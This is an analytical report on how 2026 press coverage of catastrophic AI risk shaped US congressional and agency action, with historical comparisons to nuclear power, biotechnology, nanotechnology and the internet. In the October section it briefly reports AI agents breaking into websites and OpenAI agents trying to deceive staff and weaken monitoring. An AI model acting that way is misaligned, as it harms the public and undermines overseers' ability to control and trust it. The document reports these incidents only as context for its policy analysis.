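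In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but did not make the same promise.

Politicians responded almost at once. On 13 September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries told ABC News (2026) that lawmakers needed to "act urgently". Johnson said on CNN the same day that Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with the word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry,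 according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

These statements show that leaders of both parties were talking about catastrophic risk within a week. Press coverage may not have been the main cause, because the companies' disclosures also gave lawmakers a reason to act. In a letter asking for a vote on their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal cited AI agents that had broken into public websites and said the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The part of the letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) does not mention Coxon.

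### Bills that predated the surge

Members of Congress had written most of the main bills before September.

| Bill | Date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess risks, including loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and Obernolte) | Introduced July 2026 | Require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
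| Lieu-Moran bill | Introduced before September 2026 | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Planned introduction 16 September 2026 | Require a "kill switch" that the companies would control |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Still in negotiation in late September 2026 | Details unpublished; builds on a bill that passed committee in the previous Congress |

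The FRONTIER Act came out of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). House Democrats had also set up a commission on AI in December 2025, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025). News coverage in September 2026 therefore cannot explain why Congress had these proposals.

Coverage of the warnings made sponsors more active and brought them new allies. Solender reports that Ted Lieu publicly promoted his bill while Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted theirs. Two other members, one from each party, were founding a group to work on federal AI rules. In early October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*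 that he also partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Guthrie's support matters more than most members' because a committee chair can decide whether a bill gets a vote in committee.

Comparing each bill's sponsors before and after 8 September would provide better evidence than these examples. The comparison would still have to account for the approaching election, since members of Congress try to attach their names to popular causes in an election year.

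### Who controlled the floor

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committee work and debate but fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the session after it.

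Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He said that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in tools for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, described the episode as the latest failure to advance AI legislation. Lau and colleagues counted two such attempts that Republican senators blocked that month.

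One senator can block a request for unanimous consent even if the other 99 support the bill, so a blocked request is weak evidence of how much support the bill has. In this case it is also weak evidence about party control, because the sponsor and the objector belonged to the same party. A majority leader can give a bill floor time despite one objection, but most bills then need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the use of extended debate to prevent a vote.

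John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill of his own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but he told reporters on 15 September that he was unsure it would make any progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote and pointed to other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that AI regulation hardly came up at that day's Republican policy lunch. By the end of the month, talks on the Thune-Klobuchar bill had reportedly stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the two parties had not agreed on the text and any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

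Some obstacles were unrelated to which party held the majority. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI supported the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, notes that members also disagreed within their parties. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Others resented that Trahan had gone ahead without the party leadership.

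Party control mattered more in the House, where the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess of six or seven weeks and hold votes on AI safeguards. He indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead, and it began on 17 September. Trahan said proposals were ready and that Congress needed only the will to move them. Democrats could hold press conferences and write letters, but they could not schedule a vote.

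Lack of time is a poor explanation for the House's inaction, because in the same week it passed the bill on what data centres pay for power. At the end of September, the only AI measure that Congress seemed likely to pass before the election still concerned consumers' electricity costs, and News From The States called it "relatively toothless". Republican leaders could find floor time for a problem that voters saw in their monthly electricity bills, especially when the remedy required little of the industry, but they did not find time for frontier AI legislation.

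Johnson also used the companies' own warnings as an argument against legislation. He said that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, and that "they don't need the government to tell them". He added that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Amodei's essay had made catastrophic risk more prominent, but its promise of voluntary restraint also gave opponents an alternative to regulation.

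On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. It commits participating companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, whereas the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden came almost four months after the pause letter. Both the accord and the earlier commitments preceded any law.

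Members of Congress gave other reasons for expecting little action. Stanciuc reported an Associated Press survey of lawmakers in which the Democratic senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Political scientists call this a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a problem. The incidents of 2026 were sudden and widely noticed, but nobody had reported mass casualties or lasting damage. A worse incident might have persuaded more Republicans, although this is hard to test. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate than before but no quick way to do it.

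### October, with Congress away

The disclosures continued after lawmakers left to campaign. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists new incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, some involving government websites. In one, OpenAI agents tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Because the House was in recess, even heavy coverage of these incidents could not lead to a floor vote there.

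Federal agencies could still respond. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards and recent incidents, as part of an investigation under existing consumer protection law. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Three government security and standards bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents.

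Anthropic sent a draft safety bill to a few congressional offices. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if there was an immediate and predictable danger that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but there they determine what developers must plan for and disclose.

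The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it could make blocking or suspending dangerous models harder than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic had helped create the sense of urgency in September, and within weeks it was also trying to influence Congress's response.

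Democrats prepared rival plans in case they won the election. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a bill to create a federal agency to set standards and an emergency switch that would let the government shut models down. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for constant oversight by the government and independent experts. Trahan added a bill on legal liability. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar already had a bill to ban superintelligence. Hashim and Irwin expected none of these proposals to pass in 2026 but thought Congress was at last seriously considering a wide range of options.

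### The new majority

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach the floor. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker on 18 November by 251 votes to 11 (Mesa, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, 2026).

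The change will help show how much Republican control of the floor mattered. If the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill gets a House vote in early 2027 without another surge of coverage, the previous leadership was probably the main obstacle there. If no such bill advances, disputes over state laws and how strict the rules should be are a more likely explanation.

The comparison will be imperfect because news coverage may have helped change the majority. Even if the voters who told NBC that AI and data centres mattered to them were thinking mostly about data centres, coverage could have affected the floor schedule by helping to elect the people who set it.

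The new Democratic majority can bring catastrophic risk to the floor much more easily than it can enact a law about it. Democrats need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

States may move faster. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. More states may soon have AI laws, which makes the dispute over whether a federal law should override them more important.

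Investigations do not need Republican votes or the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises to investigate subjects including AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. One of the most recent, from Jeffries on 23 November, concerned Nvidia and the Commerce Department, after a scandal over the company's chief executive and the sale of its chips to China. The scandal also strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Frontier safety will have to compete with the scandal for the attention of committees and their staff.

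Democrats had not settled which committee would handle AI. Lieu had privately urged party leaders to create a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel of members from several standing committees. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argued for a joint panel of both chambers because it considers automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors, an urgent threat. A dedicated panel could keep working on AI after news coverage faded. But select committees often lack the power to send bills to the floor, so a new panel might hold prominent hearings while the standing committees kept control of the legislation.

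In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee. In November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority over AI. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, challenged Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he would support a joint committee.

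## How AI compares with nuclear power, biotechnology, nanotechnology and the internet

The dispute over which committee should handle AI resembles an earlier one over nuclear power. A single committee controlled federal legislation on nuclear power for three decades. It lost that control two years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the moment the country turned against the industry. Congress handled biotechnology, nanotechnology, the internet and social media differently, and in several cases it passed laws before there was alarm about the technology.

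No one seems to have measured coverage of all these technologies in the same way over the same years. The closest thing is a count of articles from 2000 in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006). That year, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together ran 403 articles on nuclear energy, 373 on broadband internet, 155 on plant biotechnology and 33 on nanotechnology. Plant biotechnology got more coverage that year than in any earlier year, but still less than half as much as nuclear energy, which had been in the news far more two decades earlier.

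### Nuclear power's image before Three Mile Island

Congress legislated on nuclear power before there was an industry for the press to cover. A 1946 law created the Atomic Energy Commission, which came to both promote and regulate civilian reactors. The same law set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to protect Congress's interests in the field, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*. Later laws let private companies own reactors and limited their liability for accidents. In the 1950s and 1960s, almost all public discussion presented nuclear energy as a source of social progress and economic strength, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*.

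Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book on policy monopolies, described how completely the public image of nuclear power changed. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it dangerous and "somehow devious". To date the change, Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine article titles in the *Readers' Guide*, a periodical index, by whether an industry leader would have been pleased to see them. Favourable titles dominated until the mid-1960s, and unfavourable ones overtook them at the end of that decade, about ten years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Congressional hearings also became more frequent and more critical as other committees began to hold them.

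Other records from the period are consistent with the evidence from article titles, which are a crude guide to content. The March 1971 newspaper report *U.S. Agency Under Fire Atomic Energy Commission Faces Increasing Criticism* described attacks on the commission from congressmen, scientists, housewives and state legislators. In early 1976 three engineers at General Electric and a fourth at the government's nuclear regulator left their jobs over reactor safety. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote about their coming testimony before the Joint Committee, whose chairman had promoted nuclear power for twenty years. According to the Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, the debate had earlier been about how government should encourage the industry, but by the 1970s it had moved to plant safety, waste and the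 breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses.

Congress had already begun to break up the old arrangement. In 1974 it split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate agency. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among several other committees. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) describes a common pattern in which committees favour particular interests but new committees claim the issue over time. Utilities' orders for new reactors also fell, from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose.

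Most citizens changed their minds later than Congress did. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cites a finding that 58 per cent of people would have accepted a local nuclear plant in 1971. In a 1975 Harris poll, supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by about three to one, and the next year Californians rejected a ballot measure against nuclear power by two to one. Some editors were also slow to change. In *Harrisburg*, Nader complained that *Time* had favoured the industry and ran its first cover story on the controversy only after the accident. Nuclear power's image had soured in magazine titles and congressional hearings well before 1979, but Baumgartner and Jones went too far in writing that Americans in general were "firmly convinced" of the danger by the mid-1970s.

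Public support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979. The Los Angeles Times blamed "scare coverage" for the industry's near-paralysis afterwards, but reactor orders had collapsed five years before the accident, which weakens that explanation. Its article also quotes the sociologist Alan Mazur, who thought that public opposition to a risky technology rises and falls with the amount of reporting. If he was right, even calm and accurate articles about the accident could have increased opposition. However, coverage and opposition could also rise together because reporters write more when opponents are active.

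Congress did less after the accident than the volume of coverage might suggest. The House voted down a six-month moratorium on new construction permits, and most of the new safety requirements came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already had the power to impose them. The number of hearings kept growing, and their tone became sharper. But Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, cautioned against concluding from this that nuclear policymakers were as wary as the public.

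States had also acted before the accident. In June 1976, days before the vote on the ballot measure, California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law reserved the regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government, so California defended the law as an economic measure, and the Supreme Court accepted that argument in 1983.

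### Scientists who asked for a pause

The dispute over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began in July 1974, when a group of leading biologists who did the research warned of its risks and asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and worked out safety rules under which most of the work could resume. According to Nisbet and Huge, the scientists asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to oversee the research because they feared that Congress would otherwise legislate. The NIH issued its rules in June 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants, since it paid for much of the research.

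The argument spread anyway, and that summer the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded public hearings on a laboratory planned at Harvard. The city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied the question. In 1977 the council let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. National reporters covered the dispute, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research.

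None of the bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and new evidence suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than some had feared. The NIH rules also gave members a reason not to pursue legislation, since the laboratories were already being supervised. The press had helped put the warning on the legislative agenda, but by then the people who issued it had arranged an alternative to legislation.

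### How plant biotechnology stayed with the agencies

The Reagan administration used a similar approach for genetically modified crops. In 1986, worried that Congress might pass a special biotechnology law, it issued a framework that divided oversight among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. The administration created no new regulation and told the agencies to judge each product itself, regardless of how it was made, so they would assess a modified tomato like any other. In 1993, when the FDA approved a hormone that increases cows' milk production, it ruled that it could not base decisions on social and economic effects.

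Nisbet and Huge explain why policy decisions made within an agency tend to attract little news. The agency hears mainly from companies and scientists, who argue in technical terms. Editors assign technical subjects to science and business reporters, who have less space than political reporters and wait for an event such as a new study or a merger before writing a story. As a result, few outsiders learn of the decisions, and the agency keeps hearing from the same people. When an issue moves to Congress or the White House, political reporters cover it by writing about who is winning, and advocates send moral arguments to the opinion pages.

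They tested this on 767 articles about plant biotechnology in the *Times* and the *Post* from 1978 to 2004. The two papers ran 26 articles in 1986 and 31 in 1987. Coverage then dropped below 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s, when the agencies approved the first modified foods. Nisbet and Huge scored each frame in an article 0 if it was absent, 1 if present and 2 if dominant. From 1980 to 1987, the average scores were 1.48 for the details of regulation, 0.22 for political conflict and 0.02 for ethics.

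Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, studied coverage of biotechnology as a whole in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. Their results suggest that the small amount of coverage of the 1986 framework helped keep the decision from becoming a public issue. Ten Eyck (2005), in *The media and public opinion*, reports that Nisbet and Lewenstein concluded that coverage both reflected and affected policy decisions. Early coverage was mostly favourable. Marks and colleagues (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, note that stories about agricultural uses became more negative in the late 1990s, while coverage of medical uses seems to have been more favourable.

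Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified corn approved only for animals, had got into human food. His coalition had taco shells tested, and when the results confirmed his suspicion, he searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter. The *Post* published the story on 18 September 2000, giving opponents of modified food the kind of event they had been waiting for. Kraft recalled the shells four days later. In December it emerged that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of contamination since 1997.

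Coverage reached a record, but the two papers put only eight articles about plant biotechnology on their front pages in 2000 and seven in 2001. The disputed presidential election took up much of the news in autumn 2000. Political and general reporters wrote 12 per cent of the articles from 2000 to 2002, and business reporters wrote 32 per cent. An analysis in Choices (2005), an agricultural economics magazine, called national coverage "quite limited" even in 2001 and 2002. The affair cost StarLink's developer an estimated $100 million but changed regulation only slightly. Representative Dennis Kucinich proposed labelling and testing laws every year through 2005, and all failed.

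The comparison with stem cells is the most persuasive part of Nisbet and Huge's case. In 2001 the same two papers ran nearly 500 articles on stem cell research. Political and general reporters wrote a quarter of them, and political conflict averaged 1.02 on the frame scale. But President Bush was deciding that summer whether to fund the research, which gave those reporters a deadline and a contest to write about. The coverage may have resulted from where the policy was being decided, in which case the lack of political reporting on crops was more a result of the agencies' control than a cause of it. The technical approach also didn't keep doubts out of the papers altogether, since scientific uncertainty averaged 1.17 in the earliest period, when hardly anyone outside the field was paying attention.

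A Vermont law eventually led Congress to require labels on genetically modified food. The state law passed in 2014 and took effect on 1 July 2016, leaving food companies that had fought labelling with the prospect of different labels in different states. Within a month, and almost sixteen years after StarLink, Congress passed a weaker national standard that overrode Vermont's.

### Nanotechnology and a law about money

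Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, received large amounts of public money before most people had heard of its risks. The *Times* and the *Post* ran only 33 articles on it in 2000, so they must have run even fewer on its dangers. That April the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines might threaten humanity, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* used the idea in its plot. An environmental group called for a moratorium on some materials.

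None of this slowed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The House passed its version by 405 to 19 in May 2003, and President Bush signed the final act that December. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for research at five agencies. Congress's science and commerce committees handled the bill, and its supporters presented it mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead of other countries.

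Worries about risk did affect the act's text. It required research on ethical and environmental questions, and it ordered a study of whether the field needed standards for self-replicating machines and for the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The danger of self-replicating machines, which had appeared mostly in essays and fiction, was now a subject of study under federal law. Congress did not later pass a safety law specific to nanotechnology, and regulators relied on existing laws for chemicals, food and workplaces.

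### The "cyberporn" cover and the Communications Decency Act

*Time*'s "cyberporn" cover of 3 July 1995, which showed a shocked child at a keyboard, looks like a clear case of a magazine story leading to a law. The article described pornography as pervasive online. Within eight months, President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet.

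The dates do not support that account. Senator James Exon introduced his bill in February 1995, and on 14 June the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add it to a large telecommunications bill. The issue of *Time* did not go on sale until around 26 June, so its cover cannot have influenced the vote. To persuade his colleagues, Exon put together a blue binder of pornographic images from the internet and invited them to look through it.

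The cover could still have influenced what Congress did next. Senator Charles Grassley quoted the article on the Senate floor almost as soon as it appeared, to support his own bill. In August the House voted 420 to 4 for a different approach, which encouraged companies to filter material themselves and became Section 230. Negotiators kept both Exon's measure and the House's. If the article had been decisive, the House would have had more reason than the Senate to copy Exon's approach, because the House voted after the article appeared.

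*Time*'s main source, a study by Carnegie Mellon undergraduate Marty Rimm, also turned out to be weak. Critics soon pointed out that most of his material came from private adult bulletin boards, not the open internet. *Time* reported the criticism three weeks later, long after the Senate had voted, and the legislation continued. The Supreme Court struck down its ban on indecent material in 1997.

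Earlier articles may have contributed to the Senate's vote, because the press had been reporting on sexual material online since at least 1994. But this was one of many subjects in a very large body of internet coverage, much of it about business. In 2000 Nisbet and Huge counted 702 articles on the Microsoft antitrust case, 267 on the collapse of internet companies and 221 on the music-sharing service Napster. Congress legislated on indecency because a senator had a bill ready and a telecommunications package was already moving through Congress. The European Union's 2026 ban on nudification tools came about in the same way.

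### Social media and the limits of hearings

With social media, scandals came before the proposed laws, most of which never passed. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, testified to both chambers of Congress within a month. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook documents on Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and Frances Haugen, the former employee who had leaked them, testified that October. In January 2024 the heads of five companies appeared before senators, with bereaved parents in the audience.

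Congress has passed few laws on the subject, and the scandals explain only some of them. President Trump signed a law on websites that facilitate sex trafficking on 11 April 2018, while Zuckerberg was testifying to the House, but that law came from an earlier investigation of a classified advertising site. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban passed the House eight days after its introduction, and its sponsors presented it as a matter of national security. The Kids Online Safety Act, which answered Haugen's testimony more directly, passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in July 2024 and then stalled in the House.

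Commerce and judiciary committees in both chambers shared jurisdiction over the subject, and each could hold a well-attended hearing without agreeing with the others on a bill. The states moved faster. California passed a broad privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica stories, partly to keep a stricter measure off the ballot.

### The six histories beside AI

| Technology | Amount and tone of coverage | Main venue | Order of coverage and legislation |
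|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Heavy; favourable until the mid-1960s, then critical | Joint Committee until 1977, then several committees and a regulator | Founding laws before criticism; reorganisation after criticism but before Three Mile Island |
| Recombinant DNA | Surge of concern after scientists' own warning | NIH | Bills after coverage; none passed |
| Plant biotechnology | Light; technical, more critical after 1998 | Three federal agencies | 1986 framework before most coverage; labelling law 16 years after the peak |
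| Nanotechnology | Very light; little about risk | Science and commerce committees | Funding law before much coverage |
| Internet indecency | Alarm within heavy, business-led coverage | Commerce committees | Senate vote before *Time*'s cover |
| Social media | Heavy; increasingly critical after 2016 | Several committees; states | Hearings soon after scandals; few federal laws |
| AI | Heavy; mixed, with alarm about extinction in 2026 | Many committees, agencies and states | Varies by risk; many bills before the best-known stories |

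Unlike the nuclear and crop industries, AI's developers publicise their technology's dangers. The recombinant DNA scientists did the same, and their warning led to voluntary rules while bills stalled. The September 2026 accord between AI companies and the White House resembles that outcome. But the scientists depended on NIH grants, so the agency could punish a laboratory that broke the rules. AI companies rely mostly on private investors, and the government has no comparable way to enforce their voluntary promises.

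AI also falls under many committees at once and never had a single one to protect it. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner's *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* offers a reason why this should lead to hearings in particular. Strict rules decide which committee may handle a bill, but chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings on subjects without one. Ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new issues before rivals do. An increase in AI hearings may therefore reflect competition between committees as well as concern about AI, which is a further reason not to treat hearings as a step towards a law.

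Early state action on AI has precedents in California's ban on new nuclear plants and Vermont's labeling law for genetically engineered food. But no earlier technology in the table prompted nearly as many state laws in so short a time.

### Forecasting from one precedent

The politics of one technology can be a poor guide to the politics of another. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told the House Science Committee that public enthusiasm for nanotechnology could turn to disgust, as it had for genetically modified food. Many people in the field shared her worry. Both technologies were scientifically novel, had commercial backing and posed invisible risks, yet nanotechnology met no comparable backlash. Colvin's testimony was more a warning than a prediction, and the safety research that she and others called for may have helped, but anyone who had planned on a repeat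 of the food dispute would still have been wrong.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* argues that the public became more worried after the nuclear accident and successfully demanded more regulation, so people who want AI rules should try to shape media coverage before an AI system causes visible but limited damage. The history supports part of this argument. Distrust of nuclear power had been growing for a decade before the accident, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, opened twelve days before it.

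But the new rules came largely from a regulator that could order changes at every plant in the country, and the United States has no such agency for AI. StarLink is also a precedent for a warning shot, and it changed very little. The two events differed in the image that preceded them, which fits the essay's argument, but they also differed in severity. About 140,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island, while federal investigators could not confirm that StarLink had given anyone an allergic reaction.

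Different AI risks resemble different precedents. The Take It Down Act most resembles the Communications Decency Act, since both created crimes involving sexual material. The long dispute over children and chatbots is more like the social media hearings, and the debate over frontier safety is like the one over recombinant DNA. These resemblances are of little use for prediction, because someone who already knows the outcome can always find a precedent that fits.

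The narrower idea that state laws push Congress to act because companies prefer one national rule might hold up better, but it doesn't fit every case. It describes what happened with Vermont's labels. California's privacy law gave companies the same reason to want a federal standard in 2018, but seven years later Congress had still not passed one.

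## Whether press framing favours near-term harms or catastrophic risks

Critics have accused the press both of exaggerating catastrophic AI risks and of neglecting them. Judging either charge requires a standard for how much attention each risk should receive, and counting articles does not provide one. If 80 per cent of stories about AI risks concern near-term harms, that could be too many, too few or about right.

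### How the baseline changes the verdict

The figures in this example are invented. Newspapers publish 100 stories about AI risks in a year, 80 on near-term harms and 20 on catastrophic risks. Of 100 documented incidents that year, 99 are near-term harms and one is a narrow escape from something much worse. In a poll, 80 per cent of people say near-term harms worry them more than catastrophic risks. Experts expect near-term harms to kill 20,000 people over five years. They also see a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million, which gives an expected toll of 100,000.

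| Baseline | Near-term share | Catastrophic share | Verdict on coverage split 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented incidents | 99% | 1% | Favours catastrophic risks |
| Public concern | 80% | 20% | Balanced |
| Expected deaths | 17% | 83% | Favours near-term harms |

The last conclusion depends on putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. If the chance is 0.05 per cent, the expected toll falls to 5,000 and the coverage is balanced. If it is 0.01 per cent, the toll is 1,000 and the coverage favours catastrophic risks. Two people who accept the same count of articles can therefore disagree about whether coverage is biased because they give catastrophe different odds.

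All three baselines have problems when applied to AI. Incidents are the easiest to count. Stanford's 2026 AI Index recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. But no incident record can include human extinction, so by this standard almost any coverage of extinction looks excessive. Records compiled from news reports, like the OECD's, also repeat any bias in the news.

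If coverage should follow public concern, near-term harms deserve more of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that Americans thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, though they expected the impact of each to be about equally large. CFG, a European think tank, argues in *From catastrophic to concrete* that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, while nearer dangers such as job disruption raise concern. However, as McCombs and Shaw argued, people learn what to worry about partly from the news, so public concern is not an independent check on coverage.

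### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by late 2030, rating only the risks they knew well. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy.

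The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or higher for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody adds new safeguards. Their estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0 for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0 for concentration of power, and 12.8 for false information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 12 per cent for environmental harm, 11 for inequality and unemployment, and 9 for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes.

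The results do not clearly support either side in the argument about bias. Critics of extinction coverage often name environmental damage and job losses as the real, present harms, yet the experts gave both a higher chance of catastrophe than runaway AI once safeguards were in place. The comparison also depends on the measure used. On average severity, dangerous capabilities and false information scored almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5.

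The percentages may also be much too high for what most people would call a catastrophe. Experts may have had in mind a loss of $100 billion, which is far less serious than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. In philosophy, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of a central argument for existential risk, that AI systems will tend to seek power, and concludes that the case needs to be stronger to justify the interest policymakers have shown in it.

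The labels "near-term" and "long-term" can also mislead. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that "near-term" problems such as discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while loss of control, a "long-term" problem, could do serious damage within a decade. It adds that people on both sides support many of the same policies. An audit requirement, for example, could reveal a biased system or a dangerous one, so a researcher could reasonably count it under either heading.

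### The claim that extinction diverts lawmakers

In the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, many critics argued that talk of catastrophic risks diverts attention from present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on today's problems instead of science fiction. In June a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In October Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and "legislative attention" away from the existing ones.

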